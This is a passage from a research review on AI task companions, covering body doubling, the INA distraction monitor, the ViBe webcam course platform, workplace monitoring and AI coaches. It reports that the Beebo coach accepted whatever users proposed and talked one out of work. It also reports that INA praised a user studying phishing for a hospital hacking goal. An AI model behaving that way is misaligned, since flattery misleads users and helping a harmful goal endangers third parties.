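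Newer robots combine company with practical help. *Ethically-Aware Participatory Design of a Productivity Social Robot for College Students* (Lalwani and Salam, 2025) points out that ordinary productivity tools require sustained self-discipline, which many students struggle with. According to Tan and colleagues, Lalwani and Salam's robot, Alex, acts as a body double and also helps students manage time, prioritise tasks and regulate emotions.

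Productivity CoachBot, an earlier robot from Lalwani's group, used ChatGPT and could hold a conversation, draw up a daily schedule, send reminders and monitor study sessions. *Stakeholder Perspectives on Whether and How Social Robots Can Support Mediation* (2025) describes the robot's early results as promising, but the evaluation did not include people with a clinical diagnosis. As with coding assistants, any benefit could come from the robot's practical help rather than its company. Tan and colleagues list interviews and usability ratings as the evidence on Alex. Of the studies they list, only the bricklaying experiment measured task performance.

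### Experiments that found no effect

Ara and colleagues cite two master's theses in which body doubling had no significant effect. Annavarapu (2024), in *Comparative Study of Body Doubling in Extended Reality*, asked 40 people to type out a printed article for 20 minutes, with spelling and grammar checks switched off to make the job a little frustrating. Ten worked alone, ten beside the investigator, ten with the investigator on a video call, and ten in a headset that showed a virtual figure typing at a desk. The figure was a fixed animation that did not respond to them. Everyone was free to browse the internet or walk around, as they might with their own work.

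On average, people working alone typed 12% of the article, those with the investigator in the room typed 17%, and those in the other two groups typed 14%. The differences were not statistically significant (p = .085), and accuracy was almost identical across the groups. But Annavarapu estimates that the study had only a 37% chance of detecting a medium to large effect.

The averages also leave out two participants who behaved unusually. One, in the group working alone, typed nothing and spent the session reading the article and looking things up online. Excluding this person would make sense in a study of typing speed, but here it removes the behaviour that a body double is supposed to prevent.

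In the eye-tracking recordings, about half of the people working alone browsed the internet instead of working steadily, while most people in each of the other groups worked throughout. Annavarapu did not test this difference statistically, and assigned people to groups in rotation, not at random. Still, the recordings are a more direct measure of staying on task than word count. Most participants with a double said it had helped them, although one thought the eye tracker might have helped more than the double did.

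The other thesis is Born's *The Effects of Accountability and Body Doubling on Productivity* (Lamar University, 2024). Ara and colleagues report that it found no significant effect among people with ADHD, even though participants found the doubles motivating. Ara and colleagues also describe Annavarapu's participants as neurotypical, but Annavarapu recruited through university mailing lists and did not screen for ADHD.

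A third study, *Evaluating the Efficacy of Body Doubling for ADHD Using a Brain-Computer Interface* (Schuenke and Moore, 2025), also found that a human double had no significant effect on performance, focus or calm. Participants had medicated ADHD, unmedicated ADHD or no ADHD. They each took a reading test from the ACT, a US college entrance exam, both alone and with the double, while wearing a headset that estimated focus and calm from brain activity. The published abstract does not give the number of participants, so it is hard to judge how large an effect the study could have missed.

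Schuenke and Moore suggest that their design may not reflect how people use body doubling. Someone sitting an exam in a laboratory has already started and has little opportunity to wander off. They recommend that future studies vary how interesting the tasks are and how good the participant is at them.

These results don't necessarily contradict the bricklaying experiment. Remy and the human double did the same simple manual job as the participant, at a visible pace, while people in the other two experiments typed or read without seeing a rival's progress. The sample of 12 may also have produced an exaggerated result. So far there is modest evidence that a double who shares a repetitive task can speed it up, but no good experimental evidence that a quiet double improves reading or writing.

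### Why satisfied users are weak evidence

People who pay for body doubling often report much larger benefits than these experiments found. *Virtual Body Doubling for ADHD* describes a survey that FLOWN commissioned of its own users. FLOWN hosts online focus sessions with other people, not an AI. Of 117 users with diagnosed or suspected ADHD, 81% said they could not focus for more than 30 minutes before joining, and 52% said they could manage an hour or more afterwards.

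The survey had no comparison group, and it relied on users to recall how they had been up to 12 weeks earlier. People tend to sign up when work is going badly, so some would have improved without the service. More than half were waiting for an ADHD assessment or treatment, which some may have received in the meantime. The respondents were engaged users, so they were unlikely to include anyone who had tried FLOWN, found it useless and left. The report states that it does not establish causality, and a survey of an AI companion's loyal users would have the same problem.

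## What happens when the AI watches for distraction and steps in?

Most of the artificial companions in the experiments so far kept people company or worked beside them. A companion that monitors people for distraction can respond when their attention drifts, which might help more than company alone, but it can also interrupt people who are working. In a three-week trial of the Intent Assistant (INA), people spent less time off-task with INA than with a simple reminder, according to the AI's own estimates, but found INA more disruptive. On an Indian course platform that rewinds the video when a learner seems distracted, a few students said they left mainly because of the monitoring. Among employees, electronic monitoring is associated with slightly more stress and no better performance.

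### From a stated intention to a nudge

Choi, Kim and colleagues interviewed 11 students and office workers before designing INA (*State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention*, 2026). Eight had used productivity tools such as website blockers, and seven of them were dissatisfied. A blocker treats a site the same way whatever the person is doing there. One interviewee had switched a blocker off to study English on YouTube, then got distracted and wasted more time. Consumer products face the same problem. The Jerusalem Post reported that Fomi, the program with the splattering tomato, uses AI to work out whether someone has opened Facebook for work or for fun.

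A session with INA starts when the user types an intention, such as "study". A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, generates a short question about the subject and then another about the tools the user will need. The user can answer or skip them. The model then lists ten things the user might do, from broad to specific. If the user wants to find a men's jacket, the list runs from "Shopping" to watching jacket reviews on YouTube. The list helps the model recognise later that a video review is part of the task.

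Every two seconds, INA sends the model a screenshot, the name of the active app and, for browsers, the web address. The model returns a distraction score from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.2. If the user intended to write a report, writing it scores 0, a tutorial on the subject scores 0.2, and a game scores 1. INA treats scores of 0.5 or more as off-task. The model is instructed to give 0.6 to screens that may or may not serve the task, such as a browser's start page or a search for a file, so INA tends to treat ambiguous screens as distractions.

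INA shows a pop-up only after the user has been off-task for four seconds, so a single high score doesn't trigger one. The pop-up names the distraction and politely suggests going back to the task. Another follows every 30 seconds until the user returns, when INA displays a line of praise and the pop-ups stop. They disappear by themselves and block nothing, so the user can carry on shopping.

Users can mark each message as correct or incorrect. When a user marks one incorrect, the model guesses what purpose it missed and writes itself a rule, such as giving a lower score to YouTube search results for a lecture. INA keeps these corrections for a day at most, which limits the length and cost of its prompts.

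The model judges whether an activity fits the user's intention, which can be anything. If someone sets out to rest and watch YouTube, INA will nudge them for opening a work document. In a test where the intention was "hacking into a hospital server", INA praised the user for watching a tutorial on phishing emails and treated an ethics lesson as a distraction.

To test the scoring, two of the researchers recorded themselves doing 50 tasks and spliced the recordings into 350 sessions that mixed intended and unrelated activity. INA classified 88% of moments correctly. It detected 76% of the off-task moments, and 96% of its off-task judgements were right. Without clarifying questions or corrections, those two figures fell to 63% and 90%. The test overstated the benefit of corrections, though, because a simulated user corrected every false alarm, which real people would not do.

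### Three weeks with three programs

The trial began with 24 university students and job-seekers who had MacBooks and reported at least moderate trouble with digital distraction. Twenty-two finished. Each person used three programs in random order, each for a week and for at least two hours a day. One was INA. Another was a simple reminder that had people enter an intention, displayed it in the status bar and repeated it every 25 minutes. The third only logged what people did. All three took a screenshot every two seconds, so the trial compares ways of stepping in but cannot show the effect of being recorded.

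| Measure | INA | Simple reminder | Logging only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time off-task, scored by the AI | 0.104 | 0.166 | not available |
| Match between activity and intention, self-rated (1 to 5) | 4.44 | 4.23 | not available |
| Focused immersion, self-rated (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.34 | 2.90 |
| Workflow disruption, self-rated (1 to 5, lower means more disruption) | 3.09 | 3.91 | 3.91 |

The average session lasted 46 minutes, so the difference in off-task time between INA and the reminder comes to just under three minutes per session. The difference was statistically significant (p < .001), but it is hard to interpret because the same kind of AI judgement triggered the nudges and scored the outcome. Users could improve their score by learning which screens set off a pop-up. For example, a student who closes a helpful forum after two nudges would be scored as more focused, even though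 the forum was part of the work.

The model also had more information during INA's week, because INA asked clarifying questions and took corrections, which the reminder did not. The figures from the spliced sessions imply that the model raises more than twice as many false alarms without those features, so some of the off-task time it recorded with the reminder may have been work that it misclassified.

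Participants' own ratings of how well their activity matched their intention, which don't depend on the model, also favoured INA. But participants knew that one program contained an AI assistant, and they could easily tell which one when it began to praise them. In a stronger test, people who don't know which program was running would classify screenshots from both weeks, and researchers would also measure finished work. INA monitors only the computer, so someone who scrolls through a phone with an essay open on the screen counts as on-task.

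The immersion scores come from a questionnaire at the end of each week about how absorbed people were and how easily they blocked out distractions. INA clearly beat logging, but its advantage over the reminder was borderline. The difference was 0.40 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.88, which includes zero, yet the reported p-value is .0449, just under the usual threshold. This mismatch is probably because the researchers adjusted the p-values and the intervals for multiple comparisons in different ways.

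The reminder scored 0.44 points above logging, about half of INA's lead over logging. That comparison is just as borderline, but it suggests that much of the benefit may come from writing down an intention and seeing it again, which a program can offer without looking at the screen. In interviews, 17 of the 22 participants said that entering an intention had helped them when they used the reminder.

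One week per program is also too short to show whether people keep responding. They may start to ignore familiar pop-ups, as people often do with other reminders, or they may find INA less annoying as they learn to phrase their intentions. *Time2Stop* (Orzikulova, 2024) reported a longer trial of a related system, which used AI to choose when to interrupt people who were overusing their smartphones. Over eight weeks, the system reduced how often the 71 participants visited apps by 7.0% to 8.9%. App visits are a more independent measure than an AI's distraction score, but people who open apps less often don't necessarily get more work done.

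### Care, closeness and privacy

In interviews, all but one of the 22 participants said something positive about INA. Fourteen said it reduced their distraction or helped them return to work, while seven said so about the reminder. One participant compared INA to a car's lane-keeping system because a notification appeared the moment they drifted from studying to YouTube. Another thought of the reminder as a "post-it" on the screen, and several said they overlooked its messages because the wording never changed with what they were doing.

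Half of the participants felt cared for or managed by INA, compared with five for the reminder and four for logging. Five described closeness or companionship with INA, which nobody did with the other programs. They compared it to a secretary, a parent, a mate and a personal manager. The comparison to a parent fits the prompt for INA's messages, which told the model to act as "a friendly mother figure". Some participants especially valued the praise. One felt proud and recognised, and another felt "as if I was being cheered on". Choi and colleagues warn that seeing INA as a social being could encourage emotional attachment or over-reliance.

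Recording can affect people even when nothing responds, as it did for the four people who felt looked after by the logging program. Two participants said that being recorded made them feel monitored and changed how they behaved. This fits the earlier video-call experiment in which people solved more puzzles correctly with their own cameras on. It also means that INA's comparison programs were not quite neutral, and a week with no recording might have looked worse than the week of logging.

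Nine of the 22 participants complained that INA interrupted their work or added to their load. One participant, who had typed that they would draft an ethics application, found it useful to be asked which part during setup. Another grew frustrated at answering similar setup questions before every session. Some users also had to repeat corrections because INA did not retain them for long.

About half of the participants raised privacy concerns. One turned INA off when handling payments, and another was wary of signing up for memberships while it ran. A third was chatting in a messaging app when INA warned them not to get distracted, which they found "impressive but also a bit concerning". INA masked names and phone numbers in the screenshots it stored and discarded the originals, but it first had to send the images to an outside AI provider. Those images can include messages from friends or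 colleagues who never agreed to take part. Privacy came up about as often in interviews about the other two programs, which also stored screenshots, so participants were probably worried more about the recording than the nudges.

### Why a fairly accurate monitor can still be wrong half the time

Some interruptions are unwelcome because the person was distracted and didn't want to stop. Others mistakenly interrupt someone who is working. Even a fairly accurate monitor can make many of these mistakes, because most people are working most of the time.

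Suppose a companion checks 1,000 times on someone who is off-task at 10% of the checks. It flags 85% of the off-task moments and wrongly flags 10% of the on-task ones. This produces 85 correct alerts from the 100 off-task checks and 90 wrong alerts from the 900 on-task checks. Just over half of the 175 alerts are therefore wrong, even though the companion classifies 895 of the 1,000 checks correctly. A program that never raised an alert would classify 900 correctly.

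If the same person were off-task half the time, the companion would give 425 correct alerts and 50 wrong ones. It therefore suits very distractible people better than focused ones. If the alerts work, distraction becomes rarer and a larger share of them will be wrong.

INA's performance in the trial was probably close to this example. Three of the researchers classified 1,320 moments from participants' records, and INA agreed with the majority 90% of the time. Its balanced accuracy, which gives on-task and off-task moments equal weight, was 82%. If people were off-task 10% of the time, those two figures imply that INA caught about 71% of the off-task moments and wrongly flagged about 8% of the rest. About half of its off-task judgements would then have been wrong. If people were off-task 20% of the time, only about a fifth would have been wrong. In the spliced sessions, where nearly half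 of the moments were off-task, 4% of its off-task judgements were wrong.

Participants marked 50 of 161 messages (31%) as incorrect. This is not the error rate for nudges, because participants could also mark praise, and they gave feedback in only 90 sessions. They may also have been more likely to respond when a nudge seemed obviously right or wrong than when they were unsure.

A wrong check also doesn't always lead to an interruption. INA makes 1,000 checks in about 33 minutes, so 90 wrong ones add up to three minutes. If they are scattered, the four-second rule will filter out most of them. If they come in one stretch, because the model misclassifies a relevant page as a distraction, the student will see about six pop-ups. These are annoying, but each takes only a glance, while a false alarm on other systems is much more disruptive.

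### A course that rewinds the video

ViBe is an online course platform that watches learners through their webcams. *When Attention Guardrails Become Barriers to Learning* (Meenakshi V, Ayinampudi and colleagues, 2026) studied its use in a summer internship programme for Indian undergraduates. The platform is named after the tale of Vikram and Betaal, in which every wrong answer sends the seeker back to the beginning.

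Before the first video, learners register a photograph of their face, accept a consent form and switch to full screen. While the video plays, ViBe checks that the registered face is visible, that nobody else is in view and that nobody is speaking. If something seems wrong, an alert covers the video and shows the learner their webcam picture and the reason for the alert. If the problem lasts about two seconds, or if more than one face or an unfamiliar face appears, the video goes back to the start of the current segment. ViBe also saves a snapshot for the instructor. Learners can't skip ahead, and a failed quiz sends them back to the video before it.

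ViBe has less information about attention than INA. It detects whether a face is in front of the camera, but a learner can face the screen while thinking about something else, or look away to take notes.

The researchers used five sources of data. Two were surveys with open questions, with usable answers from 15 students who had dropped out of a one-week introduction to AI and 36 who had gone on to the next course, on web development. The other three came from the web development course: a log of 14,529 camera flags on 448 students, 615 entries in a tool for reporting emotions during lessons, and a compulsory end-of-course survey with up to 634 answers per question.

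Neither open survey mentioned monitoring, but 18 of the 51 respondents brought it up, including seven of the 15 dropouts. Four dropouts gave it as their main reason for leaving, but Meenakshi V and colleagues count course rules, such as compulsory quiz scores, as monitoring. Only two of the four left mainly because of the camera. ViBe had flagged one of them during the check before the first video, and that student never came back. The other complained that moving their head restarted the video. The remaining two left over a score threshold and limits on how they could play videos, which would have applied without a webcam. Eight of the 15 dropouts left for reasons unrelated to monitoring, such as lack of time or videos that didn't load.

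Of the 11 continuing students who mentioned monitoring, four only praised it, five only criticised it and two did both. One said having to keep the video open "meant i can not multi task". Another liked the studious atmosphere, but ViBe had questioned their identity while they were writing notes. A third said the video restarted when they drank water. In the compulsory survey, students on average rated whether the checkpoints were worth it at 3.64 out of 5 and how at ease they felt while monitored at 3.72, both somewhat above the midpoint.

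None of the 18 objected in principle to being observed. Their complaints about the camera and microphone were mostly that ViBe misread ordinary behaviour or took back their progress. This doesn't show that students in general accept being watched. Those who objected most strongly may never have enrolled, or may have left without answering the survey. Students had to accept the camera to complete the internship course, and the researchers work at the institute whose lab runs the programme, which may have discouraged some criticism.

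The camera log shows how often interruptions could happen. Among students with at least one flag, the median was 20 flags and the highest total was 253. The log does not record which flags were mistakes. Almost all the flags came after a June update made the face-matching stricter, so a more lenient setting might have produced far fewer.

Students who were flagged more often did not report feeling significantly less at ease (ρ = −0.13, p = .18), but only 103 students had data for both measures, so a weak link could easily have gone undetected. Meenakshi V and colleagues suggest that one severe interruption may matter more than many minor ones, and the students' accounts are consistent with that. The study also had no comparison course without monitoring, so it can't show whether ViBe caused more people to leave or helped others finish.

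Meenakshi V and colleagues propose replacing the automatic restart with a pause that learners can dismiss, and recording dismissals for the instructor. They have not tested this, but they describe a 2021 study of a gentler response that showed some promise. Hutt's group tracked the gaze of 287 high-school students and prompted them when their minds seemed to wander, which improved attention and retention for some students. That study used dedicated eye trackers in a classroom with a teacher present, so a laptop webcam at home might do worse.

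### What workplace monitoring adds

Employers have monitored workers electronically for decades, so there is much more evidence on this than on INA and ViBe. In *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined results from 70 samples. Monitoring had almost no correlation with performance on average (r = −.01, confidence interval −.06 to .03), although they had expected it to improve performance. Monitored employees had slightly lower job satisfaction (r = −.10) and slightly more stress (r = .11), with monitoring accounting for about 1% of the variation in stress. They were also slightly more likely to loaf online or break rules in other ways (r = .09), which monitoring is supposed to prevent.

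The results looked worse for systems that gave workers feedback. The correlation with stress was .27 with feedback and −.02 without it, and the correlation with job satisfaction was −.31 with feedback and −.10 without it. Performance was only slightly better with feedback, at .05, and the confidence interval included zero. These comparisons were exploratory, but they matter for task companions because a companion that steps in is giving feedback. The INA trial measured disruption but not stress, so it's unclear whether gentle nudges and praise avoid the problem.

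Short experiments may also underestimate the strain. Siegel and colleagues found no link, on average, between monitoring and stress in laboratory studies, but a correlation of .16 in field studies. Monitoring at work lasts longer than an experiment and can affect someone's job. But most of the field studies did not assign monitoring at random, and employers who monitor heavily may run more stressful workplaces in other ways.

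Meenakshi V and colleagues cite a survey of 1,760 students by Conijn's group, which found that online exam supervision raised test anxiety without affecting results.

How an organisation monitors people also seems to matter. Ravid, White and colleagues found in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* that workers had more positive attitudes when monitoring was more transparent and less invasive. Monitoring without an explicit purpose was not associated with better performance.

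These findings apply only partly to task companions. Half of the studies in Siegel and colleagues' analysis date from 2009 or earlier, and much of the field research took place in call centres. Few of those systems could have compared a worker's screen with the worker's stated goal. INA's users also volunteered, chose their own intentions and could turn the program off. Employees usually have to accept their employer's system and targets. ViBe's students were in a position more like that of employees, since they could not take the course without the camera.

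People might therefore find monitoring less stressful when it serves their own goals. Siegel and colleagues planned to test this by comparing systems that served the employer with systems meant to help employees develop, but they found too few studies to make that comparison for stress or job satisfaction.

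## Do people feel answerable to an AI?

Someone who chooses a task companion for their own work often has only the program to answer to, whereas monitored employees answer to their employer and ViBe's students had to satisfy the people running their course. People reach goals more often when they report their progress, but most of the evidence comes from before AI could discuss the reports. In one large health trial, an AI coach did as well as human coaches. In a small one, adding an AI coach to a fitness app produced no measurable increase in exercise. People also tend to lie more readily to machines than to humans when nobody can check.

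### What accountability consists of

Someone who tells a friend that they will write a chapter by Friday has made a stated commitment. On Friday the friend will ask to see the chapter, which is a record of whether the writer kept that commitment. The friend is also an audience whose opinion matters to the writer. If there is no chapter, the writer will face a consequence, though perhaps only an awkward conversation.

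An AI can easily supply the commitment and the record by asking for a plan, storing it and logging what happens in more detail than a friend would. It can impose a consequence only if someone gives it the power to, as Overlord's users do when they let it take their money. With the Chinese homework website, the parent who reads the report is an audience and also supplies the consequence.

It is less clear whether an AI can be an audience. A chatbot can ask a writer about a chapter and express disappointment, but the writer may not care. The writer can also delete the conversation or tell the chatbot the deadline has moved, a claim a friend would probably question.

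### When accountability helps

Even a human audience does not reliably improve people's thinking. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on judgements and choices and found that accountability can reduce biases, leave them unchanged or make them worse. People think most carefully when they learn, before making up their minds, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know, because people who know what an audience wants to hear tend to say it. It also helps if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask and cares about how they reached their decision.

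Tetlock told the journalist Julie Beck that accountability concerns "who must answer to whom for what under what ground rules". He said it nearly always affects decisions, but not always for the better. Hall (2015) lists harms that researchers have linked to accountability, including more age stereotyping and wasted resources.

In *Supportive Accountability*, Mohr, Cuijpers and Lehman (2011) applied this research to online health treatments, which many patients abandon. Patients are more likely to continue when a human coach supports them by phone or email. Mohr and colleagues propose that these patients continue because they expect to answer to someone they consider trustworthy, benevolent and expert.

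In their model, the coach and patient agree in advance on what the patient will do. The patient then answers for things they control, such as completing an exercise, rather than for results such as feeling less depressed. Research on accountability suggests that answering for results mostly makes people less likely to comply and more distressed. The coach also has to monitor the patient, but this can backfire if the patient finds it controlling. If patients learn only afterwards that they must explain themselves, they tend to make excuses instead of reflecting on what went wrong.

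A well-designed AI could follow much of this advice. It could ask on Monday which pages the writer plans to draft, explain that it will ask again on Friday, and treat missed pages as a problem to solve. But Mohr and colleagues also say that accountability requires another person's presence. They note that automated reminders help patients continue, but significantly less than human support does.

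The reminders available in 2011 could not discuss why someone had missed a session, so that comparison may not apply to current chatbots. Mohr and colleagues also use "social presence" to mean that a human is actually there, even if only by email. If it is enough to feel that a social being is there, an AI might count. They present their model as a set of hypotheses to test, and it does not directly concern getting work done. They define adherence as continued use of the online treatment, whether or not the patient follows its advice. This is closer to product engagement than to task engagement.

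### Recording and reporting progress

There is much more evidence that tracking progress helps. In *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?*, Harkin, Webb and colleagues (2016) combined 138 experiments on a total of 19,951 people, mostly about health goals such as losing weight or lowering blood pressure. Each experiment randomly assigned some people to a programme that prompted them to monitor their progress, for instance with a pedometer or a diary, and others to a control group.

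The programmes improved goal attainment by 0.40 standard deviations on average, which puts the typical participant ahead of about 66% of the control group. Some studies with disappointing results may never have been reported, and correcting for this lowers the estimate to 0.19. Harkin and colleagues think the correction is too large when results vary as much as these did. The larger studies alone gave an estimate of 0.33.

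The effect was 0.55 when people monitored their progress in public, for example by weighing themselves in a weight-loss class, 0.47 when they reported it to someone, and 0.19 when they kept it private. It was also larger in programmes that required people to physically record their progress (0.43) than in those that didn't (0.29).

The difference between reporting progress and keeping it private suggests that an audience matters, but it comes from comparing different experiments. Programmes that collected reports may also have given more feedback or attracted more committed people. Harkin and colleagues suggest several reasons why reporting might help, including accountability, public commitment and a wish to please the researchers. Reporting to an AI might not have the same effect.

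A record can be as simple as leftover candy wrappers. Harkin and colleagues describe an experiment in which Polivy's group asked dieters to taste chocolates. Those who left the wrappers on the table ate fewer than those who dropped them into a half-full wastebasket, presumably because they could see how many they had eaten. But anyone else in the room could have seen the wrappers too, so the possibility of being observed may also have affected how much they ate.

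What people monitor also matters. Monitoring a behaviour had a large effect on that behaviour (0.79) but no reliable effect on its results (0.14). Monitoring results improved them (0.62) without reliably changing the measured behaviour (0.17). A companion that logs hours at a desk might therefore get someone to sit there longer without helping them finish their work.

### Bloom, a fitness app with an AI coach

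*Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI coach adds anything to tools that already help people plan and monitor exercise. The app, also called Bloom, has a chatbot named Beebo, which appears as a cartoon bee and runs on the language model GPT-4o. Beebo helps the user make a weekly plan, reviews it with them a week later, and sends messages every morning and evening and after each planned activity. A flower on the phone's lock screen grows as the user completes the plan.

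The four-week trial took place in May and June 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 26 people to the full app and 28 to a version without AI. The second group had the same flower and notification schedule, but they planned through menus, and their notifications came from templates. They typed answers to the questions Beebo would have asked, but got no reply.

Both groups became more active. On average, people walked 1,680 more steps a day than before the study, and the share who got the recommended 150 minutes of activity a week doubled from 36% to 72%. The groups did not differ significantly. The group without AI improved more at first and then declined faster, which could mean Beebo helps people keep going, but that difference was not significant either. Jörke and colleagues note that they would have needed hundreds of participants to detect the small differences common in this kind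 of research.

People with Beebo spent 5.6 times as long in the app but did not exercise measurably more. They did report a larger increase in their belief that their activity was good for their health. Jörke and colleagues suggest that such changes in attitude could affect behaviour later, which a four-week trial could not show.

In interviews, people in both groups said that the plans, the flower and the notifications were what mainly held them accountable. One person with Beebo said, "if I don't schedule a date and time, it doesn't happen". But Beebo changed how some people saw the notifications. People without Beebo described them as reminders, while some of those with it felt that Beebo was asking after them and spoke of it as an accountability partner.

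Beebo also demanded little of participants. One said that it accepted whatever they proposed, which no good trainer would do. Another complained that "the AI kind of was talking me out of doing the work" by offering to reduce the plan. Others liked the gentle approach because it didn't make them feel guilty. The designers had told Beebo to suggest changes when a plan looked too ambitious and to be supportive when someone missed an activity. This may keep discouraged people from giving up, but it also means that breaking a commitment to Beebo has few consequences.

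Human researchers also monitored both groups. They interviewed the participants, called them after a week to check that they were complying, collected data from their watches, and paid each person between $126 and $250. This may have motivated people enough that Beebo could add little. Because everyone had some version of the app, the trial also can't show how much of the increase in activity came from the app.

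### AI and human coaches compared

*An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program* (Mathioudakis, Lalani and Abusamaan, 2025) compared an AI coach with human ones. HealthDay reported that the trial randomly assigned 368 adults with prediabetes to either a programme that used a phone app and a digital scale, with no human coach, or one in which human coaches worked with them remotely.

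After 12 months, 31.7% of the AI group and 31.9% of the human-coached group had met the target for reducing their risk of diabetes, according to Patient Care Online. Meeting the target meant keeping long-term blood sugar below the diabetic range and either losing a set amount of weight or lowering blood sugar. More people started the AI programme than the human-coached one (93% versus 83%), and more completed it (64% versus 50%).

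The trial is good evidence that people can do as well with an AI coach as with a human one, but it doesn't show that they felt answerable to the AI. The app also gave advice and tracked their weight, and its convenience may have led more people to start. Because the human programme reached the same success rate with fewer starters, it may have worked slightly better for those who took part, although people who start a programme tend to differ from those who don't.

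### The argument that nobody is let down

A sceptic could say that an AI cannot hold anyone accountable, and that a promise to it is no more than a note to oneself, because nobody is let down when the promise is broken. A friend who was expecting a chapter from a writer may have set aside an evening to read it, and may take the writer's next promise less seriously. An AI has given up nothing, and the writer can just close the window.

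Experiments on cheating give some reason to doubt that people feel answerable to an AI. In *Honesty in the Digital Age*, Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018) asked people in Zurich to toss a coin ten times at home and report the results, which nobody could check. They paid about $2 for each reported win. People who reported to an experimenter on a voice call claimed an estimated 8% of their losing tosses as wins, compared with 23% of those who filled in an online form.

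People who texted the experimenter were almost as honest as those who called. People cheated about as much with an automated system that played recordings of the experimenters' voices as they did with the form. A separate survey suggested that this is because people who report to a machine have less sense that another person is there and worry less about what others think of them.

In a second experiment, people chose whether to report by call or by form. Those who had claimed more wins in an earlier round, and so had probably cheated more, were more likely to choose the form. If the same is true of check-ins, the people who most want to avoid answering to another person may be the ones who choose an AI.

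Maréchal and colleagues collected data for the first experiment in 2013 and 2014, and their machines could not hold a conversation. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025) describes a more recent experiment by Biener and Waeber in which people were still more honest with a human than with a chatbot. But people in that experiment were as honest on a plain online form as in a chat with a human, so the earlier result for forms may not hold generally.

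Protte and Mir Djawadi also cite experiments in which people cheated less beside a robot or a digital avatar than alone, provided it showed some awareness of the situation, even if it could not intervene. A companion that visibly responds to what someone is doing may therefore have some of the effect of an audience, even if a recorded voice does not.

### Adding a penalty

Protte and Mir Djawadi's own experiment tested what happens when a machine can catch people lying and penalise them. Each of 170 students drew a card numbered from 1 to 6 and reported the number in private. One winner per session received 15 euros times the number they reported. Before the payment, either a human or a computer might check the winner's card, and could cut the payment if the report was false. Nearly all the cards were 2s, so the researchers could tell who had lied.

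When students knew the rules for checks and penalties, 48% of those facing a human lied, as did 49% of those facing a computer, and they exaggerated by similar amounts. When the rules were secret, 40% lied to the human and 58% to the computer. That difference was not significant, but those who lied to the computer exaggerated more. Nearly half of the students facing the computer claimed a 6, compared with about a fifth of those facing the human.

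With clear rules, then, it made no detectable difference whether a human or a machine did the checking. Each group had only about 40 students, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. It also can't show how much the penalty deterred lying, because everyone faced a possible check. Still, the results suggest that a companion that can fine people, like Overlord, should tell them exactly when it will.

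Cheating for money is also quite different from failing to study. Someone who falsely tells a study companion that they worked gains no money, and they may be more willing to admit failure to an AI if they feel less judged by it. The experiments are more relevant to companions that reward or penalise people based on what they report, because those companions give people a reason to lie.

### Can a record and a prompt be enough?

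An AI might help even if people don't feel answerable to it, just by getting them to set a goal and check their progress. Monitoring progress in private still had a small benefit in Harkin and colleagues' analysis, and most participants in the INA trial said typing an intention helped even when the program only repeated it back to them.

*AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) reports a more direct test, with 323 people in three groups. One group set goals with an AI chatbot, another worked through a written questionnaire, and a control group did neither. After two weeks, the average score for goal progress was 3.45 in the chatbot group, 3.34 in the questionnaire group and 3.02 in the control group. The chatbot group scored significantly higher than the control group (p = .016), while the difference between the questionnaire and control groups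 was just short of significant (p = .076). The chatbot and questionnaire groups did not differ significantly (p = .54).

The researchers attribute the benefit to social accountability, but these scores are weak evidence for that. Participants rated the chatbot far more interactive than the questionnaire (5.07 versus 1.97), yet the two led to almost the same progress. They rated the two similarly for structured reflection, which could explain most of the benefit. The researchers also asked people how accountable they felt, but a link between that feeling and progress would not prove that accountability caused the progress, because people who care more about their goals might report more of both.

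The study doesn't rule out a benefit from the conversation, though. If the groups were about equal in size, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 standard deviations in favour of the questionnaire to 0.35 in favour of the chatbot. The upper end is as large as the chatbot's whole advantage over the control group.

Another advantage of a chatbot over a questionnaire may be that it can ask again. People often avoid finding out how they are doing, which Webb's group calls "the ostrich problem". Harkin and colleagues suggest that this avoidance is why prompting had such a large effect on how often people monitored their progress (1.98 standard deviations). If a companion asks every evening how many pages someone has written, the question is harder to avoid, even if the person doesn't care about the companion's opinion.

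An email could contain the same question, but it couldn't help much with the answer. If the writer replies that a source was missing, a chatbot can help them decide what to write instead. Bloom's participants mentioned this kind of help more than any other use of Beebo. For example, when rain ruined one participant's planned walk, Beebo helped them think of walking around a shopping mall.

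## Do people feel less judged by an AI, and does that help them work?

People who don't feel fully answerable to an AI may also worry less about being judged by it. They generally expect to feel less judged by a machine than by a person, though not free of judgement. It is much less clear whether this helps them work. In two experiments, students came up with fewer ideas when they thought an AI was monitoring them than when they thought a person was. In another, people wrote more when they knew an AI would grade them, but the quality was lower relative to the length.

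### Developers with ADHD

Pimenova and colleagues asked their 14 software engineers with ADHD about working beside colleagues, friends and AI. Working beside other people gave many of them structure that planning apps had not. One works in 25-minute blocks with her sister, and they chat in the breaks so she stops thinking about the problem. Another works remotely and goes to coffee shops because it helps to know others are working too. Some also valued pair programming, in which two developers work on the same code, because a partner could explain an unfamiliar system and catch obvious mistakes.

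But human company also made some of them anxious. A developer with 25 years' experience liked his teammates but said, "I don't want them to watch me work". He traced this to a childhood feeling that he was doing things wrong and that people could see it. He valued body doubling but hesitated to ask anyone to join him. Another developer wanted to try it but was routinely too anxious to set up a session. During sessions, some were afraid to ask basic questions, which can leave mistakes uncaught. They also had a professional reputation to protect, and sharing a screen could show the whole team when they lost concentration.

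Ten of the 14 had a positive view of AI coding tools, and only one avoided AI completely. Pimenova and colleagues report that working with an AI eased the anxiety of having a person watch. They argue that people can pause or ask basic questions without shame because an AI has no expectations of them. However, one developer said they felt more positive about pair programming with an AI than with a human because the AI doesn't interrupt with small talk. Some of the comfort may therefore come from quiet and control.

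The developers also felt that something was missing from the AI. One said he could relate to a person who gets bored and needs a break, but an AI that suggested one would be "doing it just to placate me". Another did not want emotional support from a tool and said, "I don't want to befriend it". A third thought that an AI would feel more human if it offered a coffee break.

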